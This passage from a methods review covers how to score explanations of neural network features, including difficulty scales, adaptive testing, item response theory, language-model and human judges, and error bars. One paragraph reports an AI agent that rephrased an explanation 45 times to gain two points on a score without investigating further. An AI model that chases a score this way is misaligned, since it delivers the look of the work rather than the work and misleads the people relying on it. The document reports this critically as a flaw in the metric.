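Zimmermann and colleagues varied activation strength in their 2023 study of vision models. For each unit, they ranked the training images of ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, by how strongly each image activated the unit. In the standard test, they drew the reference images from the top 180 and the test images from the next 20. They chose weakly activating images in the same way from the other end of the ranking.

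The retest with less extreme images used two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on 400 million web images. The retest added three levels of difficulty to the standard one.

| Difficulty | Strongly activating test images | Images that activate the unit more strongly, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the references | about 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 10,000 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 50,000 |
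| Very hard | 85th percentile | 150,000 |

Accuracy dropped sharply between the easy and medium levels. The researchers describe this step as slight, but it moves the test image about fifty times further down the ranking. With photographs as references, accuracy was lower still at the harder levels. The researchers did not test synthetic references at those levels.

Nearly every unit became harder to judge, but some lost much more accuracy than others. A unit's loss was only weakly related to its accuracy on the easy test, so a ranking of units from that test may not hold for ordinary images. Part of this pattern could be noise, because the design allowed a standard deviation of ten percentage points in each unit's accuracy. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level, but the results were similar when only those 63 were counted.

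The harder test would be unfair if the strongest images and the test images activated a unit for different reasons. To check, the researchers plotted the activations of 15 units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong activations. This only partly addresses the concern, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two retested models, and a unit that responds to two things can still have a single-peaked distribution if their activations overlap. In that case, the drop in accuracy would be due to the references showing only one of the two things.

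### An automated version of the image test

Human tests are too expensive to repeat at many difficulty levels for every unit. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. For each test image q, they calculated its average similarity to the strongly activating references, minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones:

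Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The right choice is the image with the larger Δ. A logistic curve converts the difference in Δ between the two images into a probability of choosing correctly. The researchers set its steepness using human results for 5% of the units. The average probability over 20 trials is the Machine Interpretability Score.

The automated score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across individual units. The researchers thought the maximum possible was 0.82, because each human score came from only about 30 answers. Across 14 combinations of model and test condition, the correlation was 0.98. Several of those conditions came from two models, and were probably the difficulty levels from 2023. If so, some of the agreement arises because less extreme images lower both scores.

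As a stronger check, the researchers used the automated scores to predict human accuracy on new units. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The scores averaged 0.99 for the high group in both models, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. The researchers then tested 236 people on these units. Their accuracy was close to the predictions, with a correlation of 0.85 across the units.

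The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Model averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91. The best units scored about 0.95 in every model, so most of the differences came from the worst units. This pattern may partly be a ceiling effect, since the main analysis used the most extreme images. The researchers also ran a version with images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which leaves more room for the top scores to differ.

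Their experiments with SAEs may show the same problem. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, SAEs brought no clear improvement. In a ResNet-50 layer that averaged 0.854, they raised the score to as much as 0.922. SAEs may have helped only in the second layer, or the first layer's scores may have been too close to the test's ceiling to show an improvement.

### A threshold score

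Instead of reporting accuracy at one level of difficulty, a tester can report the difficulty at which accuracy falls to a fixed target. Solving the psychometric function for a target p gives this threshold score:

x* = α + (1/β) ln[(1 − γ − λ)/(p − γ) − 1]

With a target of 75%, the two explanations in the earlier table score 0.59 and 0.74, so a judge using the second can reject negatives that are much closer to the positives.

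A similarity threshold is meaningful only if judges make more errors on negatives that score as more similar. This may not hold for embedding similarity, because a judge using the explanation "any 'stop'" can reject the negatives closest in meaning and still accept a distant one about a bus stop. Its accuracy could then rise with similarity. A tester should first plot accuracy against similarity for many explanations, and try another scale if accuracy doesn't fall as similarity rises. For features that depend on a word and its context, a scale could start with unrelated passages, continue with passages that share the word, and end with minimal pairs.

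The scale must also mean roughly the same thing for different features. A test at a similarity of 0.7 might be easy for a feature about recipes and almost impossible for one that distinguishes "has" from "have". If so, a tester can compare thresholds only between explanations of the same feature.

Even on a good scale, the ranking can depend on the target if the curves have different slopes. Suppose one explanation has a threshold parameter of 0.60 and a slope of 20, and another has a threshold parameter of 0.65 and a slope of 5. The second has the better score at a target of 75%, 0.63 to 0.60, but the first has the better score at 90%, 0.52 to 0.33. Reporting scores at both targets, or the whole curve, shows the reversal.

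Some explanations have no threshold score. An explanation that covers only 45% of the positives cannot have a balanced accuracy above 72.5%, even if the judge rejects every negative. Another explanation may still have an accuracy above 75% on the closest negatives in the corpus, so the tester can report only that its threshold is beyond the hardest level tested.

### Staircases

Testing a fixed range of difficulties to find a threshold wastes many items, because most are far too easy or too hard. Adaptive methods choose each item based on earlier answers. The hearing researcher Georg von Békésy introduced an early version, the staircase, in 1960. The sound grew quieter while the listener could hear it and louder when the listener could not.

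A common version is the two-down one-up staircase. After two right answers in a row, the next item is one step harder. After any wrong answer, it is one step easier. If p is the probability of a right answer at the current level, two right answers in a row have a probability of p². Otherwise the judge is wrong on the first item, with probability 1 − p, or right on the first and wrong on the second, with probability p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p². The staircase settles where steps in both directions are equally likely:

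p² = 1 − p², so p = √0.5 ≈ 70.7%

Requiring three right answers gives p³ = 0.5, so p is 79.4%. Requiring only one gives 50%, which is useless in a two-alternative choice because guessing also scores 50%.

For example, a judge gets two items right at a similarity of 0.4, so the similarity rises to 0.5. It gets two more right, and the similarity rises to 0.6, where it gets the first item right and the second wrong. The similarity drops to 0.5, the judge gets two right, and the similarity returns to 0.6, where it misses the first item. The direction changed at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, so the estimate after nine items is their average, 0.57. A real run needs more changes of direction, since a few lucky guesses can move the staircase a long way. For the curve with a threshold parameter of 0.60, a long run would settle near 0.63, where accuracy is 70.7%.

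### QUEST

A staircase chooses the next item using only the last few answers, while QUEST, a method vision researchers published in 1983, uses every answer so far. QUEST starts with a probability for each possible threshold, sets each item's difficulty to the threshold that currently seems most likely, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each answer. The user sets the slope, guessing rate and lapse rate in advance.

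Suppose the threshold parameter is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, the other parameters are unchanged, and the judge answers an item whose similarity is 0.6.

| Possible threshold | Before | Chance of a right answer | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 28% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 74% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 85% | 38% | 19% |

A wrong answer changes the estimate more than a right one, because a right answer may be a guess. QUEST usually needs fewer items than a staircase, but its estimate can be wrong if the assumed slope or lapse rate is far off.

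### Item response theory

Staircases and QUEST need a difficulty scale before the test begins. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each item's difficulty from the answers of many test takers. In the version used by Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test takers. The information an item provides about ability is

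I = a²P(1 − P)

and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√ΣI. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses this to explain why very easy and very hard items are of little use: information is highest at P = 0.5 and approaches zero near 0 or 1. If a is 1, a hundred items with P = 0.5 give a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred with P = 0.99 give one of 1.0.

These formulas assume that a very weak test taker gets everything wrong. In a two-alternative choice, guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%, so the model needs to include a guessing rate. The most informative items are those with an accuracy of about 81%, and they provide 36% as much information as the best item without guessing. With five alternatives, the most informative items have an accuracy of about 65% and provide 68% as much information.

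Hofmann and colleagues fitted their model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then used it to test partly trained versions of six other language models, choosing the most informative remaining item at each step. With ten items per benchmark, they predicted a language model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier selection method. On MMLU, their method was more accurate and more stable than random selection with fifty times as many items. The ability estimates accounted for the better predictions, while adaptive selection made the results more stable.

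*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar procedure that begins in the middle of the ability scale. The procedure picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that a few items don't dominate the test, and stops when the standard error is small enough. Such a test should report estimated ability, not the share of right answers. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that accuracy on the selected items may not match accuracy on the full benchmark. A staircase, for example, keeps every judge's accuracy close to 71%.

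Item response theory is harder to apply to explanations than to language models, because all language models can take the same benchmark but only explanations of the same feature can share test items. Estimating an item's difficulty would require many explanations of its feature, and most features have only one. A tester could instead use features with several explanations to fit a predictor of difficulty, based on properties such as shared words and similarity. Item response theory may also help find faulty items. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong labels, so if good and bad explanations fail a negative equally often, its activations are worth rechecking.

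### When a fixed set is enough

Adaptive methods save human participants from answering hundreds of uninformative questions, but with a language model as judge, a tester can often afford to ask every question. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices, detection with GPT-4o mini cost about $125 for five million passages. Testing one explanation on 100 passages at each of eight difficulty levels would cost about two cents, or $20 for a thousand features.

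A fixed set of items measures the whole curve, including the slope and lapse rate, and the judge can answer the items in any order or all at once. Every explanation of a feature is also tested on the same items, which makes comparisons fairer. Adaptive testing is still worthwhile with human judges, with expensive models that reason at length, or when someone has to write each item. It may also be worthwhile for very large SAEs, since testing 16 million features with a fixed set would cost about $320,000.

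A compromise is to select a small set of informative items once and use it for every test-taker. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares this with adaptive testing. To choose the set, it drops items on which models hardly differ, then ranks the rest by their total information across models. Scores for some models will probably be less precise, because items that suit most models may be too easy or too hard for others.

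### Items chosen because a judge failed

Keeping only the items that one judge got wrong makes a test harder, but it also biases the test against that judge. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent. On the 200 items that the first judge missed, it scores 0% and the second scores 80%, although they are equally good. Real judges share some mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but the selection would still favour the second judge. The same bias arises if a tester collects passages that expose errors in one explanation and then uses them to compare it with another.

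Selecting the items a judge fails also concentrates mislabelled items. Suppose 2% of 1,000 items have the wrong label and a judge gives the true answer 95% of the time. The judge gets 49 of the 980 correctly labelled items wrong. It also appears to fail 19 of the 20 mislabelled items, because its true answers don't match the labels. Of the 68 items that look hard, 28% are mislabelled.

Choosing items by a property fixed in advance, such as a shared word, avoids both problems. If a tester uses past answers instead, those answers should come from judges and explanations outside the comparison. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* similarly selects items with one group of models and evaluates the selection on another.

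### Difficulty matched to each feature

Adjusting the difficulty separately for each feature can hide differences between features. If a judge is 80% accurate on one feature with negatives at a similarity of 0.8, and 80% accurate on another with negatives at 0.4, the scores are equal even though the first test was much harder.

McCann's proposed discrimination score tests each feature against its own nearest neighbours, so the difficulty varies by feature. A feature with no close neighbours gets a much easier test, and a vague explanation of it could outscore a precise explanation of a feature with many close ones. The score is better suited to comparing explanations of the same feature, since the neighbours don't change.

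Comparisons between SAEs have the same problem. If one SAE's features have closer neighbours than the other's, taking negatives from neighbours gives that SAE a harder test. Also scoring both SAEs on random negatives, as the study of standard and bypass SAEs did, helps readers see how much the choice of negatives matters.

### Explanations of known quality

Reference explanations, or anchors, can show whether a test has the right difficulty. The simplest low anchor is a shuffled explanation, like those in the controls described earlier. For a high anchor, a tester can invent a feature with a known rule and give the judge that exact rule. The feature could be a program that marks "stop" after "won't", for example.

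Damaging a correct explanation by a known amount produces anchors of intermediate quality. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* does this by adding cases to those a concept covers or removing some of them. In one theoretical analysis, the damaged concept still covers every activation, but only half the cases it covers are activations, so it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

This anchor shows how weak random negatives can be. If the feature fires on one passage in 10,000, the damaged explanation wrongly matches about one other passage in 10,000. A test with 100 random negatives has about a 1% chance of including such a passage, so it would almost always give the exact and damaged explanations the same score. A tester can raise the difficulty until the two scores clearly differ, and stop before the exact explanation's score also falls towards chance.

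Anchors also make scores easier to interpret. Suppose the wrong explanation scores 52%, the half-precise one 78% and the exact one 93%. On a scale where the wrong explanation is 0 and the exact one is 1, a new explanation that scores 80% gets (80 − 52)/(93 − 52), or 0.68, and the half-precise one gets 0.63. The new explanation is far from perfect, even though 80% might sound good.

Colin and colleagues use a low anchor for each feature in the clicking test that replaced their forced choice. If p is the activation at the click, with a maximum of 1, and p_μ is the mean activation, a click above the mean scores

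0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ)

A click with an activation of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the mean activation is 0.2, but only 0.6 if the mean is 0.5. Without this correction for the mean, a feature active over most of the image would look easy to locate.

A low anchor can also show that a scoring method inflates all scores. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares two methods that translate parts of a network's weights into lists of words, by scoring how closely the words in each list are related. The new method scored higher than the old one even on randomly generated weights, so a direct comparison would have greatly exaggerated its advantage. The automated image score was also above chance for a ResNet-50 before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The untrained network is therefore a better baseline than 50% for a claim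 about what training adds.

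## People and language models as judges

Even with well-chosen items, a score depends on both the explanation and the judge. A weak judge given the exact explanation of the "stop" feature may overlook the condition about "don't" or "won't" and accept "bus stop", so a correct explanation gets a low score. If the explanation is only "refusals to stop", a strong judge may work out the missing detail from the passages shown, and the vague explanation gets a high score.

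Chen found an extreme case of the first problem. Two small open models, with 322 and 421 million parameters, used GPT-4's explanations to simulate the 400 OpenAI neurons. They scored 0.01 and 0.00, no better than with shuffled explanations, whereas GPT-4 had scored 0.16. A tester with only the small models would have concluded that the explanations were worthless.

### How much the model matters

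In 2024, EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations depended on the size of the judge, though the scores correlated across sizes. Paulo and colleagues likewise got lower scores from a smaller judge. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave similar scores in detection and fuzzing, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average. Simulation is the harder task, so a better judge probably has a larger advantage in it.

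Newer models still sometimes disagree. *From Input to Output* (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments of explanations for 250 SAE features, using the same evidence and rules. They agreed on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about a feature's effect on the output and on 80.4% of decisions about its function.

*C²R* (2026) reports closer agreement on a test of whether features activate on unseen passages. Scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE training method. GPT-5-mini also matched human answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The match rate may overstate how well the model judges. If the correlation refers to the same yes-or-no answers, and people and the model said yes equally often, only about 5.5% of the answers were yes, so a judge that always said no would have matched people about 94.5% of the time.

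The same model can give different scores on different computers. On the stored fuzzing tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812. When Chen ran Llama's published weights locally with the same prompt, the score was 0.861. The two Llama scores differed by almost as much as the stored Llama and Gemini scores. Random variation in the answers should mostly average out over 500 features, so a difference in software or numerical precision is a likelier cause.

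Differences of this size matter because the gaps between SAEs are often smaller. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. In Chen's local test of the same two SAEs, the larger one scored 0.025 lower, though the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The two tests also used different explanations and passages, so the judge may not be the only reason their results differ.

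Testers should report the judge's exact version, the software that ran it, the prompt and the settings. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that includes the explainer but not the judge, which they kept fixed in their experiments. *FADE* (2025) names a dated version of its judge, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. Knowing the version is little help once a provider withdraws the model, as happened to Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, but anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can keep using it.

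Separating the effects of a judge model's size and version is also useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does this with four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2.

### When the explainer is also the judge

A model may understand its own explanations better than another reader would. If it counts "return" and "reverse" as "movement words" when writing an explanation, it will probably do the same when judging. The simplest fix is to use a judge from a different model family, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where Qwen and Mistral judge each other's explanations. But swapping the roles changes the explainer and the judge at once, so a difference between the two results could come from either.

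Testing all four combinations separates the effects. These scores are invented:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations by A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Explanations by B | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The average is 0.785 when a model judges its own explanations and 0.745 when it judges the other model's, an advantage of 0.04. A better explainer or a more lenient judge would raise both averages equally, so neither can account for the difference.

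### Wording

A prompt can make the task unclear. The detection prompt that Paulo and colleagues used has the judge "return 1 if the sentence is correctly labeled", but detection passages have no labels. The instruction probably came from the fuzzing prompt. A large model can work out the task from the examples that follow, but a small one may not.

The wording of the explanation matters too. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash judge three paraphrases of each explanation and measured the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that paraphrasing did not affect the scores.

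| Test | Features of Pythia-160M | Features of Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The researchers conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording. However, their fuzzing scores were unstable under every change they tried, so some of the variation may be unrelated to the paraphrases. Scoring the same wording several times would show how much the scores vary without any paraphrasing.

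*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes checks that a tester can adapt. A reliable judge should change its answer when an item's meaning is reversed, but not when only the formatting or phrasing changes. For explanations, the tester could replace "'stop' after 'won't'" with "'stop' except after 'won't'" and see whether the answers flip. Averaging scores over a few paraphrases also makes the result less dependent on one wording.

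### Several passages in one prompt

Many tests save computation by showing the judge several passages together. Delphi shows five, and the evaluation in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) shows 15. But the judge can then use the passages to correct a flawed explanation. If three of five passages contain "won't stop" and one mentions a bus stop, a judge given the explanation "any 'stop'" may notice the pattern and reject the bus stop passage. In the intruder tests, models could often find such patterns without any explanation.

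A fixed number of positives also helps the judge. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. For each feature, the program selects 19 windows of text centred on activations and ten random windows. The explainer gets 15 of these windows, and the judge gets the other 14 and lists those it predicts will activate the feature. If the explainer's windows are all activating, the judge always gets four positives and ten negatives. A judge that learned this could pick the four best matches even when the explanation loosely fits six windows, which would hide the explanation's fault.

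The cleanest fix is to give the model each passage in a fresh context. For 100 passages in groups of five, Paulo and colleagues' detection test uses 17,000 input tokens, of which 11,900 are repeated instructions and examples. Asking about one passage at a time would take roughly four times as many tokens, but nearly all of the increase is repeated text, for which providers may charge less. If that is still too expensive, the tester can randomly vary the number of positives in each group and test a sample of passages one at a time to see how much grouping changes the score.

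Judging items separately also limits the damage from badly formatted replies. In Chen's test of Gemma 3 27B, the scoring program could not read 2,017 of about 8,100 replies, compared with 16 for Llama. In 210 cases the only problem was an extra comma at the end of the list, but the program discarded the answers to the whole group. A tester should use a program that tolerates small formatting errors or restrict the judge to valid answers, and report formatting failures separately from wrong answers.

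### Order, reasoning and probabilities

In a forced choice, counterbalancing means showing every pair twice, with the positions swapped. Suppose a judge gives the first passage a 90% chance of being the positive when the positive is first, and a 60% chance when it is second. If the judge only picked a passage, it would pick the first both times and be right once. The probabilities contain more information. Converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), they are 2.20 and 0.41. Half the difference, 0.90, is the evidence for the positive, and half the sum, 1.30, is the preference for the first position. Without that preference, the judge would have given the positive a 71% chance in either order.

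Five alternatives have 120 possible orders, but the tester needs only five rotations of the list to put each alternative in every position once. For groups of yes-or-no items, the tester can shuffle the passages differently on each run.

Every explanation in a comparison should get the same token limit, set high enough that the judge's replies rarely reach it. In the protein study, a 16-token limit ruined performance on easy items. Reasoning before answering should help a judge apply an explanation with several conditions, but it also gives the judge more opportunity to find patterns in the other passages. Fresh contexts reduce that risk.

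Probabilities distinguish a confident yes from a hesitant one, and they let the tester correct for response bias later. If a judge reasons before answering, though, the probability of its final word may be close to 0 or 1 even if another attempt would produce a different answer. The share of yes answers over several attempts is then a better measure of confidence.

The program that reads the probabilities also needs checking. Chen first read only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and 21 of 100 test passages failed because at some position none of the 20 was a valid number. Reading the top 100 fixed nearly all of these failures. The answer scale can also affect conclusions. With a ten-level scale, the judge Jev and GPT-4 did not differ clearly in how well they ranked tokens, but with four levels Jev was significantly worse.

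### Paying people to judge

People disagree with one another too, and their time is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues address both problems in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). They studied explanations for neurons in two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept it described. The score was the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations, over the full range of activations rather than just the strongest.

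Having people label all 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600. The researchers used 180 images per explanation, with three raters each. They used five methods to explain 100 neurons in each of two networks, which produced 1,000 explanations. The whole study cost $2,160.

To choose the images, the researchers first used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate where each concept appeared. They sampled images in proportion to the size of

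activation × estimated presence of the concept

with both quantities standardized, and drew a fifth of the sample at random in case SigLIP was wrong. They then weighted the results to undo the selection. An image ten times as likely to be picked as under random sampling counts a tenth as much. This reduced the number of images needed about thirteenfold.

The ratings were combined using Bayes' rule and an estimated error rate of 23% per rater. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images, and two of three raters see it in a particular image. That result is 3.3 times (0.77/0.23) as likely if the concept is present as if it is absent, so the probability that it is present is 15%, even though a majority vote would count it as present. If all three raters see it, the probability is 66%. This method needs about a third as many ratings as simpler ones. The starting probability, 5% in this example,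 can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP.

The table averages the correlations over the two networks.

| Explanation method | Same starting probability | Starting probability from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| DnD | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.113 |

Linear Explanations ranked first in both comparisons, which the researchers think is because only it was designed to explain the full range of activations. DnD and MAIA, which use language models, did no better than simpler methods, partly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce explanations that are too specific.

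The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. The version in the study used SigLIP to find its explanations, and SigLIP also helped to judge them. Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.067 with SigLIP's starting probabilities but by only 0.016 without them, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant on either network.

Better raters would also help. In a trial on ten neurons, agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.40 among crowdworkers and 0.77 among three of the researchers. Crowdworkers may also favour simple explanations over ones that need specialist knowledge.

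### Experts who scored below the software

In a 2026 project, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether an AI agent could explain features better than delphi, which writes an explanation in a single pass over the examples. They first inspected delphi's explanations of 50 features from Gemma 2 2B and rejected 19. Seven had the wrong scope, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the model's next word, three were hard to read and two were factually wrong.

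The agent could write test sentences, look for counterexamples and change a feature's activation to see the effect on the model's output. Human interpretability researchers also wrote explanations, using similar tools on the Neuronpedia website. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and served as the judge. The table shows average scores on 27 features.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
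|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts may have explained the features worse. They had the best average score on only one of the 27 features, and careful investigation can lead to an explanation that is too complicated or simply wrong. But people are probably not worse than language models at explaining features in general, since both EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by the two scored about the same. The experts in the new project wrote for a different purpose, with instructions to cover edge cases, define the feature's limits and describe its effects on the output.

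The other reading is that the score misses what people value, and one feature supports this strongly. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any passage that fits the first explanation also fits the second, and few random negatives contain "thus far" or "to date". The two explanations would therefore have scored similarly if the judge had applied both correctly. The low score must come mostly from how the judge read the expert's longer sentence, which described the individual words that activate the feature.

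Another expert wrote that a feature anticipates a word related to applications. This explanation scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for delphi's description of the input. The expert may have understood the feature better, but detection tests explanations against what is in a passage, not what comes next. Embedding scores, which don't use the judge, were nearly equal for all three kinds of explanation. That fits the second reading, but embedding is too coarse a measure to settle the matter.

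The agent's behaviour also shows that the score rewards rephrasing more than investigation. On one feature, it rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for studying effects on the output, because the results didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both delphi and the agent.

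Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features may limit how high any explanation can score. The experts' results are weak evidence for this, since the other explanations scored much higher on the same features. A better experiment would give the same explanations and passages to human judges and to a model from another family. If the experts' explanations still scored low, the explanations would probably be at fault, but if people did well with them, the original judge would be. Tian and colleagues also found features that looked interpretable to them despite low automated scores, so the problem may extend beyond these 27 features.

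### Which judge to aim for

The right judge depends on who will use the explanations. If people will read them, the judges in the final test should have the same background as those readers. Crowdworkers can judge an explanation such as "plural nouns", but not a description of an enzyme's binding site. Human results are hard to compare over time because the raters change, so each new study should repeat some items and explanations from an earlier one.

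A fixed model with published weights is the best judge for comparing SAEs or explainers across papers, provided the software and prompt stay fixed too. But its weaknesses also stay fixed, so as explainers improve, it may give low scores to explanations that a newer model could apply, and developers may learn to tailor explanations to its quirks. Checking a sample with people and with a newer model would reveal both problems.

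The strongest available model is the natural judge if AI systems will use the explanations, or if the test is meant to measure how much information an explanation gives a capable reader. But scores may then rise each year even if the explanations don't improve. EleutherAI suggested fitting a calibration curve to convert scores between judges. Because a curve can correct average scores but not changes in which explanations score highest, it is safer to keep the old items and explanations and rescore them with each new judge.

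## Sampling variance and the number of items

Even with a fixed judge, retesting the same explanation on new passages will usually give a different score. Any other part of the procedure that changes adds its own variation.

| Source | What could change in a second test | What reduces the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Items | the passages used to test a feature | more passages per feature |
| Features | the features the tester happens to pick | more features |
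| Draw | the examples the explainer sees, and often the test passages too | averaging several draws |
| Corpus | the kind of text the passages come from | several corpora, or one that matches the intended use |
| Explainer | the model that writes the explanation | using the same explainer throughout a comparison |
| Wording | the phrasing of the explanation | averaging over paraphrases |
| Judge | its answer to the same question, or the model itself | repeated answers or probabilities, and a fixed model |

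Adding items and features reduces only the variation from those two sources. If a tester uses one corpus and one explainer, every item shares those choices, so their effects don't average out.

### The error of a single score

If a judge answers n independent items and is right with probability p on each, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a judge that gets 70% of items right, the standard error is 0.14 with ten items and 0.05 with 100. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. With ten items, it runs from roughly 42% to 98%, which is too wide to reliably distinguish an excellent explanation from a useless one. With 100 items, it runs from roughly 61% to 79%.

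Balanced accuracy has separate errors for the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, its standard error is

½ √(H(1 − H)/n₊ + F(1 − F)/n₋)

Neuronpedia's usual split of 20 positives and five negatives is inefficient. At a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, it gives a standard error of 0.092, while 12 positives and 13 negatives would give 0.073.

The standard error of d-prime also depends on the height φ of the normal curve at the two criteria:

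√(H(1 − H)/(n₊ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n₋ φ(z(F))²))

A judge with 84% hits and 16% false alarms on 50 positives and 50 negatives has a d-prime of 1.99. φ is 0.243 at both points, so the standard error of d-prime is 0.30 and its confidence interval is about 1.4 to 2.6. For the lenient judge described earlier, with 98% hits and 50% false alarms, the standard error rises to 0.45, because a small change in a rate near 100% changes d-prime a lot. Balanced accuracy has a standard error of 0.037 for both judges.

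### Items from one feature

These formulas apply to one explanation of one feature. A tester who wants the average score for a whole SAE can't simply pool all the items, because items from the same feature share an explanation. The judge will probably get most of them right if the explanation is good and many wrong if it is bad. The hundredth item from a feature therefore adds much less information about the SAE than the first item from a new feature.

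Suppose true accuracy varies between features with a standard deviation τ, and individual answers vary around their feature's accuracy with a standard deviation σ. With J features and n items each, the standard error of the average is

√(τ²/J + σ²/(Jn))

If τ is 0.20 and σ is 0.45, a test with 50 features and 100 items per feature has a standard error of 0.029. A tester who treated all 5,000 answers as independent would get 0.007, about a quarter of the correct value. The 5,000 answers estimate the average only about as precisely as 290 independent answers would.

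Language model benchmarks have the same problem when several questions share a passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Repeated answers to one item also form a group, as *evalci* (2026) points out, and so do answers to paraphrases of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

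A simple way to get the right standard error is to calculate one score per feature, then divide the standard deviation of those scores by √J. The result includes the variation between features and between items.

### Many features or many items

The table shows three ways to divide 5,000 items, with the same values of τ and σ.

| Features | Items per feature | Standard error of the SAE's average | Standard error of one feature's score |
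|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.45 |

Testing more features gives a better estimate of an SAE's average, but each new feature needs an explanation, which also costs money. If an explanation costs as much as c answers from the judge, the most efficient number of items per feature is (σ/τ)√c, or about ten when c = 20.

The opposite allocation is right when someone wants to know about one particular feature, for example because they plan to use it to monitor a model. Testing other features doesn't reduce the error in that feature's score, so all the items should go to it. Likewise, if someone cares only about a fixed list of 50 features, variation between them is no longer a sampling error, and testing each with 100 items gives their average score a standard error of 0.006.

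Comparing two SAEs takes more features than estimating the average accuracy for one. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores for their larger and smaller Gemma SAEs that differed by three points. A tester would need about 1,050 features from each SAE, with ten items per feature, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in average accuracy at the 5% significance level.

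### Asking the judge again

A judge may answer the same item differently on another attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation caused by the choice of items. Averaging several answers to each item reduces only the first kind.

In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two-thirds of the variance then comes from randomness in the answers. Asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance. New passages are therefore a better use of the judge's time than repeats, unless the feature is so rare that there are no more passages.

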